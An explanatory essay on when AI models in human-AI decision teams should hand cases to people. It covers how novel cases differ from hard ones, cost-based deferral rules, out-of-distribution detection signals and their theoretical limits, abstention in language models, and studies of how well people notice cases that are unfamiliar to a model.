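# Who should notice novel cases in human-AI decision teams and trigger deferral

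## What deferral is, and the ways a case can be new

Deferral means passing a decision from an AI model to a person instead of using the model's answer. Online platforms use it to moderate content and payment firms use it to catch fraud, because both have far more cases than people to review them. In fraud detection, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, suggest that human analysts review about 5% of purchases. A deferral policy is the rule for who decides each case, and the trigger is the signal that starts a handover. Most research on these policies concerns cases where the model is known to be unreliable. Much less of it concerns novel cases, which are of a kind absent, or nearly absent, from the data used to build the model and the policy.

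A photograph of a scar is a new case for an algorithm trained only on other skin conditions. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) analysed a public contest for algorithms that diagnose skin lesions from close-up images. The organisers supplied 25,331 training images of eight conditions. The test set also contained scars, eczema, psoriasis, infections and other conditions outside those eight, which entrants could give a ninth label, "not trained". The 25 best algorithms gave that label to about 10% of the scars and labelled 44% as basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer that is pink, as scars tend to be. Across all the unseen conditions, they chose a malignant diagnosis for 47.1% of images and the correct ninth label for 11%, roughly what random guessing among nine labels would achieve.

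Eighteen dermatologists classified a sample of the same test images. They got 26% of the unseen conditions right, compared with 6% for the algorithms, although the algorithms did better on most of the familiar ones. Sending the scars to a dermatologist would have helped, but the dermatologists still got most of the unseen conditions wrong.

### Noticing, judging and handing over

Deferral involves three acts that people often treat as one. Someone or something has to notice that the case is unlike earlier ones. Someone has to judge who would decide it better, because the case may be just as unfamiliar to the human as to the AI. And the case has to reach the human in time, with enough information to act on.

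Many systems perform only some of these. A novelty detector, which scores how unlike the training data a case is, does only the noticing. The simplest deferral policy passes on every case in which the model has low confidence, without judging whether the person would do better. Leitão and colleagues object that the person may be no more accurate than the model on some of those cases. The same gap appears in work on language models, which tend to overestimate their competence. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose, before attempting a question, between solving it and delegating it to a stronger system. They labelled the training data only by whether the model itself could solve each question, and assumed that the stronger system would do better.

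A traffic incident in Austin, Texas, shows what can happen when such an assumption fails. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car met a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash. This is deferral only in a loose sense, because a school bus is not a novel case and the car requested a fact instead of handing over the whole decision. The car did stop and its question reached a person, but the assumption that someone several states away would read the scene correctly was wrong.

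### Three ways to be new

A case can be new because familiar things appear in unfamiliar conditions. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), a comparison of detection methods, gives the example of a vision system used at night, where the categories match its training data but its accuracy will probably drop. In *Generalizability and usefulness of artificial intelligence*, networks trained on the contest's 25,331 skin images misclassified 31.1% of the melanomas in a new collection. Some of those errors would have occurred on the old images too, but accuracy on melanomas was significantly lower on the new ones.

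A case can also belong to a category that the training data lacked, such as the scar, or a bicycle shown to a system that was trained without any. Much of the work on out-of-distribution cases (cases from outside the distribution of the training data) covers only this kind of novelty. *COOkeD* (2025), which proposes one such detector, describes the convention that a known category in new lighting or a new style counts as in-distribution, because the classifier should be able to handle it. The melanoma result suggests that it often can't. Anyone choosing a detector by its published scores therefore needs to know which kind of novelty the scores cover.

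A case can also be new because of something missing from the input, even when the input looks ordinary. Suppose a patient mentions that a surgeon removed a mole from the same spot last spring. The dermatologist will think of a scar. A model that receives only the photograph lacks this information, and so does a detector that works from the same photograph. Psychologists call a version of this the broken-leg problem, after an example of Paul Meehl's. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, allow for it in their formal set-up, where the expert may have information beyond the model's inputs, for instance because privacy concerns keep it from the model. They describe deciding when to defer without that information as the hard part. For this kind of novelty, the trigger has to come from a person or another source of data.

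### Hard cases and novel cases

It is easy to mistake a hard case for a novel one. A hard case has many precedents, but their outcomes differ. For example, of a hundred earlier lesions that looked like the current one, sixty may have been benign and forty malignant. Given the available inputs, the uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome, so another hundred examples would leave the split about the same. The uncertainty in a novel case is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of relevant data. Such a case has no precedents, and more examples would reduce the uncertainty.

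*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), makes much the same distinction, between "ambiguity rejection" and "novelty rejection". It adds that a model can err on well-documented cases because its form is too simple, like a straight line fitted to a curve, and more data will not fix that either. The sources of novelty it lists are mostly mundane: training sets that omit some situations, broken sensors, gradual changes in the world, and inputs designed to mislead the model.

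They also note that a feature missing from the inputs can show up as ambiguity, which complicates the example of the removed mole. If some earlier patients with similar photographs had surgery, their outcomes in the training data will differ from the others', and the model's confidence will be suitably low. If none did, its confidence can stay high.

The distinction affects whether asking a person can help. When an outcome is as random as a coin toss, a person looking at the same photograph can't predict it better than the model can. But a person may have seen many examples of something that is new to the model, as dermatologists have with scars.

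A fall in accuracy does not show whether cases are new or only harder. With the unseen conditions left out, the median contest entry reached a balanced accuracy (its average hit rate across conditions) of 68% on images from a Vienna clinic and 49% on images from a Barcelona clinic. Both clinics had supplied training images, and the Barcelona images appear to have been mostly harder, so it would be wrong to attribute the gap to novelty.

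Test sets can also hide the problem. The contest's test set holds 8,238 images, and *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* reports that 2,047 of them belong to the unseen category. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* tested a later system on only the remaining 6,191. That is a defensible choice for a system built for eight diagnoses, but the resulting accuracy figure does not measure how the system handles scars.

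### When to abstain and when to ask

Selective prediction lets a model answer only when its confidence passes a threshold, and abstain otherwise. In the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) describes the method's results using coverage, the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk, its error rate on those cases. A model that answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 24 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 3%. A higher threshold lowers coverage, and also lowers selective risk if confidence tracks correctness.

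A model can defer the right share of cases and still misjudge which ones to defer. One model that Yang and colleagues trained chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics questions itself and could solve 81.8%, but it made the wrong choice on 21% of the questions.

In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out where to put the threshold. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none, and a deferral carries a fixed penalty c. If p is the highest probability that the model gives to any class, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p. The model should therefore defer when 1 − p > c, or equivalently when p < 1 − c.

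*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses a loss of c = 0.2 for abstaining, which puts the threshold at 0.8. A classifier with this threshold would pass a lesion with a top probability p of 0.70 to someone else, because answering has an expected loss of 0.30 and abstaining has a loss of 0.20. It would answer for lesions at 0.88 and 0.96. Errors in p therefore change the decision to defer only if they move p across 0.8.

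Chow's c is the same for every case, which amounts to assuming a person who is equally reliable on all of them. Mozannar and Sontag drop that assumption. Let q be the probability that the person decides this particular case correctly, and a the cost of asking. Deferring now has an expected cost of (1 − q) + a. Answering still costs 1 − p. The decision should go to the person when

q − a > p.

A person who is right 85% of the time on every kind of case, at an asking cost of 0.05, gives 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, and Chow's threshold of 0.8 returns. Once q varies, the two rules can disagree:

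| Model's top probability (p) | Person's probability (q) | Chow's rule, c = 0.2 | Team rule, a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.85 | abstain | defer, since 0.80 > 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | abstain | model answers, since 0.57 < 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | model answers | defer, since 0.93 > 0.90 |

The case with p = 0.60 is hard for both the model and the person, so passing it on would waste the person's time. In the case with p = 0.90, the model does well, but the person does better by enough to justify asking. Learning to defer is an attempt to make this comparison from data, by training the policy on records of when the model and the person were each right.

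### What novelty does to the rule

Both rules minimize expected loss if p and q are correct, but nobody has estimated either of them for a novel case. For such a case, the model extrapolates p from its training data. The usual classifier design makes this worse because the probabilities of the listed classes must add up to 1. If the list has eight diseases, a classifier shown a photograph of a scar must divide all the probability among those eight, and it can give nearly all of it to one. The value of q comes from records of the person's earlier decisions, which contain no such case.

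Suppose the model gives the scar a 0.95 probability of being basal cell carcinoma, and the dermatologist has been right on 80% of familiar lesions. With a penalty of 0.05 for asking the dermatologist, the team rule compares the dermatologist's 0.75 with the model's 0.95 and leaves the case with the model. But a model with no category for scars cannot be right, and the contest results suggest the dermatologist has about a 26% chance. Using those figures, the rule compares 0.21 with 0 and gives the case to the dermatologist.

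Even on familiar cases, q is less dependable than it looks. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou and Wynn (2026) point out that most work on learning to defer treats the expert's reliability as fixed, although fatigue and cognitive biases change it over time. Leitão and colleagues add that the world changes too, as when fraudsters adapt their tactics in response to detection, and that the standard method cannot model this.

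On paper there is a repair for Chow's rule. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) and *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) both derive the best rule for a stream that mixes familiar and out-of-distribution cases. In the second derivation the model abstains when a score s(x) is too high:

s(x) = r(x) + λ · p_out(x) / p_in(x).

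Here r(x) is the model's expected error on the input x, and the fraction compares how probable x is among out-of-distribution cases with how probable it is among familiar ones. The weight λ depends on the penalties. When errors on out-of-distribution cases carry no penalty, the fraction drops out, leaving Chow's rule.

To calculate p_out, a designer has to know what the novel cases will look like, and cases that can be described in advance are much less novel. The designer can guess instead, but then the rule is only as good as the guess. The fraction also doesn't help with the removed mole, because the photograph is ordinary. And because these are rules for abstaining, they don't include q, so they can justify taking a case away from the model without giving any reason to think that a person would do better.

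Some illustrative numbers will make the later arguments easier to compare. Suppose a stream of 100,000 cases contains 100 novel ones. The model fails to flag 30% of the novel cases, or 30, and a person who looked at the same 100 cases would fail to flag 40%, or 40. The model answers all 99,900 familiar cases with an error rate of 5%, and it also answers the 30 novel cases it didn't flag, getting every one wrong. Its selective risk is then 5.03%, compared with 5.00% if the stream had no novel cases. Few organisations would notice that difference in a monthly report.

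## Testing whether the model recognises unfamiliar cases

A novel case can trigger deferral only if someone or something recognises that it is new. The model is the obvious candidate because it already processes every case. To test it, a team mixes familiar cases with kinds of cases absent from the training data and records a signal for each, such as the model's confidence. After choosing a threshold for the signal, the team can calculate the miss rate (the share of novel cases not flagged) and the false alarm rate (the share of familiar cases flagged). Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the probability that a random novel case is scored as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

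### Highest class probability

The signal that takes the least computation is the top probability p from Chow's rule. The softmax function computes p from the classifier's raw scores for the classes, and the system flags the case if p is low. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this measures uncertainty about which known label fits, when the question that matters is whether any of them does. A low p can flag a new condition that falls between two known ones, but it can also flag a familiar lesion in light so poor that the classes are hard to tell apart. A scar that strongly resembles one known class gets a high p and is not flagged.

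A model can also be unsure how to label a familiar kind of image. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, show several objects, so more than one label is right. Models trained on ImageNet tend to give these photographs low top probabilities, although they are as familiar as any others. When Li and colleagues tried to distinguish these photographs from images of new categories, the AUROC was only about 0.6. They also ran 14 models on images from outside ImageNet, with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of the outside images also passed.

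One might expect the top probability to fall as cases get further from the training data. For a very common type of network, it eventually does the opposite. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a straight-line function of the input. Now take almost any input and multiply it by a growing factor α. Since there are only finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on each class score changes at its own constant rate, and the lead of the fastest-growing class increases without limit. With two classes, softmax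 gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the lead. If d is 0.2α, then p is 0.73 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 50.

The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because they have a maximum brightness and can't be scaled up indefinitely. But a network can still assign high confidence to unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and tested it on other images. As a remedy, they also tried training the network to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes when it receives noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence.

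| Images shown to the network | Mean top probability, ordinary training | Mean top probability, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ten categories | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| Objects from other categories (CIFAR-100) | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |

With ordinary training, the network was more confident about noise than about photographs of unfamiliar objects. The remedy solved the problem for noise but made no difference for the unfamiliar objects, which are much closer to the novel cases a working system will meet.

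### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same task, usually from different random starting points. Disagreement among them comes closer to the distinction between hard and novel cases. Suppose two models each give a lesion a 50% chance of being malignant. They agree that the case is hard. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50%, but now the doubt is about which model is right, and more data could settle it. The usual way to separate the two is with entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

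total uncertainty = average uncertainty within the models + disagreement between them.

The total is 1 bit in both examples. Disagreement accounts for none of it when both models give 50%, and for 0.92 bits when they give 99% and 1%.

Ensembles are good at finding errors on familiar cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compared four ways of scoring confidence, and averaging five networks came closest to ranking every right answer above every wrong one.

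Disagreement between models can reveal new conditions and new categories, as long as the training data leave the models free to differ about them. But this signal tends to weaken as the training set grows. Li and colleagues tested this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a range of final layers that fitted the data. With more training data, the range narrowed and disagreement became worse at detecting novelty. The extra examples of familiar things had made the models agree, but unfamiliar things were no less likely to turn up. In the skin contest, five networks could all have learned that pink lesions are usually basal cell carcinomas, in which case they would agree on that diagnosis for a pink scar.

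### Distance from the training examples

Before its last layer computes the class scores, a network has turned the image into a long list of numbers, its features. A distance signal compares these features with those of the training examples. One common version, the Mahalanobis distance, uses the mean features μ_c of each class c and a matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those means. If e(x) is the feature list of a new case x, its score is

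s(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

A high score means the case is far from every known class, relative to normal variation. The score can catch a scar that the classifier confidently labels as cancer but that lies far from any real cancer. It can also catch changed conditions, such as a new camera, if they alter the features.

Training does little to make a network learn features that don't help distinguish its training classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats, and using Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs as unfamiliar gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

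Bigger models trained on more varied data are better at recognising unfamiliar cases. Li and colleagues estimated how much better by training a separate classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and new images, which no real detector would have. Even with features from the largest model they tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect when the new categories resembled the familiar ones.

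Real detectors fall short of this ceiling partly because most features are irrelevant to any given kind of novelty and only add noise to the distance. Keeping only the most relevant features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing them required examples of the novel images, and in one model the features that worked best for one collection made detection worse on two others.

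### Conformal p-values

None of these signals comes with a natural threshold. Conformal p-values, which Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, developed for detecting outliers, supply one for any of them. The team sets aside n familiar cases that played no part in building the signal and scores them. For a new case, it counts how many of the n score at least as high, calls that number k, and computes

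p = (k + 1) / (n + 1).

If 999 cases are set aside and 9 of them score at least as high as the new one, p is 10/1,000, or 0.01. The system flags every case whose p is at most a chosen level α. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives the guarantee that a case from the same distribution as those set aside has at most an α chance of causing a false alarm.

This guarantee holds for any signal, even a useless one. If the signal were a random number, the system would still raise false alarms on no more than 5% of familiar cases at α = 0.05, but it would miss at least 95% of the novel ones. Conformal p-values therefore detect only the kinds of novelty that the underlying signal detects. The guarantee no longer holds if the familiar cases change, for instance because the clinic has bought a new camera.

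When novel cases are rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the false alarm rate is low. In the stream of 100,000 cases with 100 novel ones, α = 0.01 allows about 999 false alarms. If the system catches 70 of the novel cases, someone has to review 1,069 flags, of which about one in fifteen is real. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) describes the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard way to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flags in a batch of cases. When novel cases are this rare, the procedure requires much smaller p-values, so it will tend to miss more of them.

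### Stated confidence and repeated answers

Because language models write free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, users can ask them how confident they are. The reply could in principle mention any kind of novelty the model can describe, even a gap in the input, which a classifier limited to eight diseases cannot report. But earlier work reviewed in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) found that the confidence models state is often too high.

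Another signal is agreement among repeated answers, also called self-consistency. The system asks the same question several times, with some randomness, and counts how often the same answer comes back. A variant called semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing. If the model is guessing at an unfamiliar question, its answers should vary. But Terven and colleagues note that consistent mistakes can escape detection. For example, a model that misreads a new type of form in the same way five times would show perfect agreement.

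Yang and colleagues compared how well several such signals predicted whether a 4-billion-parameter model could solve a mathematics question. Self-consistency over five answers had a macro F1 score of 0.78 (1 is perfect), and semantic entropy scored 0.75. The lowest probability the model gave to any token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer did about as well, at 0.76, and required one answer instead of five. Signals taken before the model attempted an answer scored at most 0.57 without special training. These scores measure how well the signals predict failure, and a model may fail on a hard question as easily as on a new one.

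### Why no detector works on everything

Better signals may well appear, but there is a limit to what any signal can guarantee. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that if novel cases can be anything at all, no procedure trained only on familiar cases is sure to approach the lowest achievable error on a mixture of familiar and novel cases as its training set grows.

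The procedure receives no novel cases, so it builds the same detector whatever they turn out to be like. That detector has to accept some range of inputs, or it would flag every familiar case. Without an assumption about the novel cases, they could fall within that range and go unflagged. At worst, a familiar case and a novel one could produce the same photograph, and no detector working only from the photograph could classify both correctly.

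Even without that kind of overlap, detection can remain impossible. Fang and colleagues proved this for detectors of limited complexity, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended the result to detectors of any complexity and to a weaker standard of success. Any finite set of training examples leaves gaps, which may contain novel cases or familiar ones that have not come up yet, and there is no way to tell which from the examples alone.

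Garov and Chaudhuri also showed that detection is possible under certain assumptions. One such assumption is that every novel case lies more than some known distance τ from every possible familiar case. A detector can accept a case if it is within τ of a training example and flag it otherwise. It will never accept a novel case, and it will raise fewer false alarms as training examples cover more of the familiar range. Distance signals rest on roughly this idea, so they can fail when there is no such gap. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, for example, left no such gap between cats and dogs.

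How pessimistic to be about detecting unfamiliar cases is partly a matter of taste. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have convenient properties, such as a gap. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection can work for images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) obtained impossibility results under the field's common evaluation measures.

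Designers can also supply the missing assumption through examples, by adding an "anything else" class to the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network then handled bottles and cans correctly, because they resemble cups. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

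### What happens to abstention as cases change

Selective prediction depends on a signal that ranks right answers above wrong ones. If the ranking were perfect, a model with 80% accuracy could answer 80% of cases without error. Rabanser and Papernot measured how far real models fall short of this. They distorted a simple artificial dataset, corrupted photographs with increasing severity, and tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a different hospital system. The shortfall grew as the changes became more severe. The cases that remained after abstaining on low-confidence ones were no longer the easy ones, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". These tests all involved familiar categories in unfamiliar conditions, so they don't show how abstention would handle an unfamiliar category, such as a scar.

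Rabanser and Papernot explain why rescaling a model's confidence, the usual fix for overconfidence, does little to improve abstention. Rescaling adjusts confidence so that, for example, answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, but it mostly leaves the ranking of cases by confidence unchanged. For any given coverage, the model therefore answers almost the same cases and makes almost the same mistakes.

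In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied abstention as the test data moved further from the training data in two stages. They trained models on about a thousand sentences from US company filings to pick out the names of people, organisations and places. They then tested the models on about 300 sentences each from other filings, financial news and general Twitter posts. The table gives results for a small language model with half a billion parameters. Its AUROC figures measure how well correct extractions are distinguished from wrong ones, not novel cases from familiar ones.

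| | Filings | Financial news | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with at least one error | 34.3% | 58.8% | about 95% |
| Errors after abstention | under 2% on the most trusted 40% | roughly 15–25% at low coverage | no usefully large clean subset |
| AUROC, probability of the whole output | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| AUROC, probability of the name alone | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| AUROC, agreement among five answers | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |

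The probability of the whole output was the best of these signals on filings but the worst on news and tweets. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the model writes its answers in a fixed format, with many brackets and labels that are easy to predict whatever the text is about. These easy tokens kept the average probability above 0.9 on tweets, even for wrong answers. A team that chose its signal by performance on familiar data would have picked the one that deteriorated most on unfamiliar text.

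Some of the 95% error rate on tweets is probably due to their difficulty. The tweets contain about two names each, compared with about one in the filings, so each tweet gives the model more chances to make an error. The model is also tiny by current standards, although a version three times as large still made an error in 86% of the tweets.

When nearly every answer is wrong, ranking the answers cannot turn up many correct ones. A useful signal would still fall for almost all of them, so a threshold chosen on familiar cases would stop nearly everything. The signals did not reliably fall. Even agreement, whose values were otherwise fairly realistic, was unreliable at its highest values on news and tweets, where the model could be consistently wrong. Zheng and colleagues recommend checking for a severe shift in the incoming text before relying on the confidence of individual predictions.

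In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence falls when it is given less of a video. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now several generations old, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, first from up to 18 frames and then from 6. Its median stated confidence was 0.9 both times. Ortiz concludes that the model does not detect the loss of evidence.

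Other results from that experiment are less negative. With the full set of frames, a confidence threshold cut the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, and the model answered 63.7% of the questions. With 6 frames and the same threshold, the model abstained more often, answering 53.7%, and its error rate stayed at about 9%. A third of the questions were of a type that a single frame can answer, so there was less reason for confidence to drop on those. The median hides changes lower in the distribution, which is one reason to examine results at the threshold.

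A system could instead adjust its threshold as it runs. Lee, Jung and Park (2025) do this in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, using users' thumbs up or down. The usual guarantees for abstention assume cases drawn independently from one fixed distribution, but theirs holds even if someone chooses the questions adversarially. However, it covers only the total number of errors, and the excess it allows grows with the square root of the number of cases. For 100,000 cases the square root is about 316, before any constants. The model in the running example got 30 novel cases wrong, so it could fail on every novel case it answered and stay well within such a bound.

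### How often language models guess

Most abstention tests for language models measure whether a model declines to answer when it does not know. If a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention, a model should always guess. Terven and colleagues instead used a threshold τ and gave 1 − τ points for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This is equivalent to Chow's rule with τ = 1 − c, so a model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds τ.

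They compared ways of applying this rule to Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. The simplest was to ask the model whether its own answer was true and convert the result into a probability. They also trained a separate selector on 8,000 earlier answers marked right or wrong. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set, NQ-Open, the selector still did better than the simple filter but scored below a system that abstains from every question. Both sets consist of short factual questions, so even a modest change of dataset was enough to produce this result.

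Another measure is how often a model guesses. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and reports the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the remaining 400, a model with a rate of 59% would answer 236 wrongly and abstain on 164, while a model with a rate of 4% would answer 16 wrongly and abstain on 384. The rate doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that abstained on every question would score 0%, the best possible result.

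AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark, covers a wider range of reasons for withholding an answer. These reasons include missing information and false premises, according to Terven and colleagues.

These tests only partly measure whether a model recognises novelty. A model may be unable to recall an obscure footballer's birthday even though its training data contains many questions of that kind. A question with a false premise, such as one about the king of France in 1990, can also be of a familiar kind. Conversely, a good model may correctly read an insurer's new claims form that is unlike anything in its training data. Some questions are both novel and impossible to answer from memory, such as those about events after training ended. A low guessing rate is therefore good evidence that a model abstains when it can't recall a fact, but weak evidence that it would flag an unfamiliar kind of case.

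It is also hard to tell whether a case is new to a language model, because outsiders rarely know what was in its training data. Terven and colleagues caution that their test questions were new to the study but may have appeared in the model's original training. A team can often establish only that a kind of case is absent from the data it used to tune its own deferral policy.

### Running the test on one's own model

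A useful test includes several kinds of novelty, because success on one is weak evidence of success on the others. To test a new category, the team can remove every example of one condition from the training data, retrain the model, and use the removed examples as novel cases. If it can't retrain the model, it has to collect cases from a category it has good reason to think was missing from the training data. To test a new setting, it can use cases from another clinic, camera or type of document. It should save at least one kind of novelty for the final test, since a signal chosen to detect scars may not detect infections.

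The familiar cases in the test should include plenty of hard ones, such as lesions that experts disagreed on. Otherwise, a signal that only separates easy cases from everything else may score well. The team should report false alarms separately for the hard cases to show whether the signal detects novelty or just difficulty.

Zheng and colleagues chose their thresholds on familiar data and froze them before looking at any results on shifted data, a procedure worth copying. A threshold tuned on the novel test cases will look better than it would in use, where nobody has labelled examples of the novel cases to come.

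The main result is the miss rate at that threshold for each kind of novelty. The AUROC can be fairly high even when the miss rate is also high. Hein and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.850 on house numbers for the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, 78.3% of the house numbers also passed.

The team also needs to know whether the model was right about the cases the system failed to flag. Suppose it tests 200 scars and 200 familiar lesions photographed with a new camera. The system misses 120 of the scars (60%) and 150 of the new photographs (75%). The model diagnoses 130 of those 150 photographs correctly, so the camera leads to only 20 wrong diagnoses, while the scars lead to 120. Li and colleagues make the related point that when conditions change only mildly, it is often better for a model to cope than to raise an alarm. Making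 the signal more sensitive to cameras would mainly send people cases that the model can already handle.

Missing information needs a separate test, in which the team can delete information the model normally receives, such as the patient's age or the doctor's notes. The team can then see how many more cases fall below the threshold and whether the error rate on the rest holds steady. This test can't cover facts the model never receives, such as the removed mole. Catching these cases depends on whether the people who know the facts would notice.

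## Testing whether people recognise unfamiliar cases

The example of the removed mole is a version of an argument that the psychologist Paul Meehl made in 1954, in a book comparing expert judgment with simple formulas. Suppose a formula uses facts such as age and academic field to give a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken a leg, any sensible person would lower that estimate. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that the data behind it contained none. People can adjust without such data because they know that someone with a leg in plaster will probably stay at home.

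Meehl mostly argued for formulas and warned that people see broken legs far too often, though his broken-leg example is often cited in favour of human judgment. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the research in 1989 and concluded that clinicians who were free to override a formula found too many exceptions and made more wrong corrections than right ones.

For example, suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 900 right. Ten of its 100 errors are real broken-leg cases. A person reviewing the predictions spots eight of the ten and reverses them, but also reverses 30 others because of facts that only seem decisive. If the formula was right on 27 of those 30, the person has corrected 11 errors and introduced 27, and accuracy falls from 90% to 88.4%. With yes-or-no predictions, overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overridden predictions were wrong.

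A test of whether people notice novel cases must therefore measure false alarms as well as misses. Experimenters rarely measure either directly, because they seldom ask people whether a case looks new. They usually record whether people answer correctly and how often they follow the AI, so any conclusion about noticing is an inference from those measures.

### People and a model on the same unfamiliar cases

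Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, suspected that earlier experiments had given people too little chance to contribute because the test cases came from the same distribution as the training data, where a model does best. Liu and colleagues set up three tasks in which half the cases were unfamiliar to the model. In two of them, participants read seven facts about a defendant and predicted whether that person would violate the terms of pretrial release (the ICPSR dataset) or reoffend within two years (COMPAS). The researchers trained the models for these tasks only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, so younger defendants were unfamiliar. In the third task (BIOS), participants read a short online biography and chose among five professions. The unfamiliar cases were biographies of fewer than 281 characters.

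Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited online and divided into six groups. One group worked without AI. The others saw the model's predictions with the reasons highlighted while they practised, and some also saw them during the test. Some groups could change the inputs and see how the prediction changed. Everyone judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases.

| Accuracy | People alone, familiar | Model alone, familiar | People alone, unfamiliar | Model alone, unfamiliar |
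|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violations (ICPSR) | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions (BIOS) | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The model's lead over people shrank in all three tasks and disappeared in ICPSR. But random guessing would score 50% on the defendants, so neither people nor the model did much better than chance on the younger ones. People's accuracy also fell by about five points in both defendant tasks, although young defendants are hardly new to people. Young defendants may be harder to predict, in which case part of the model's decline is also due to difficulty. Liu and colleagues also chose the age and length limits, and the random sample, to make the model's accuracy drop as much as possible. That was reasonable for studying how people respond to a drop, but the size of the drop is a poor guide to how much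 accuracy a working system would lose.

The human-AI teams did not outperform the AI alone. On familiar cases, every group did worse than the model. On unfamiliar cases, the groups roughly matched the model in the defendant tasks but did worse in the biography task.

In ICPSR, participants agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often when the defendant was unfamiliar to the model. At least part of this difference must come from people and the model judging young defendants differently, rather than from people noticing errors, because it also appeared in the group that never saw a prediction. For that group, "agreement" only means that their own judgments happened to match the model's. In the biography task, there was mostly no such difference.

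A more basic reason not to expect participants to notice the novel cases here is that a 22-year-old defendant does not look odd. To recognise one as a novel case, a participant would have had to know that the model's training data contained only older people. When a case is new to the model but ordinary to a person, nothing about the case itself will prompt the person to step in.

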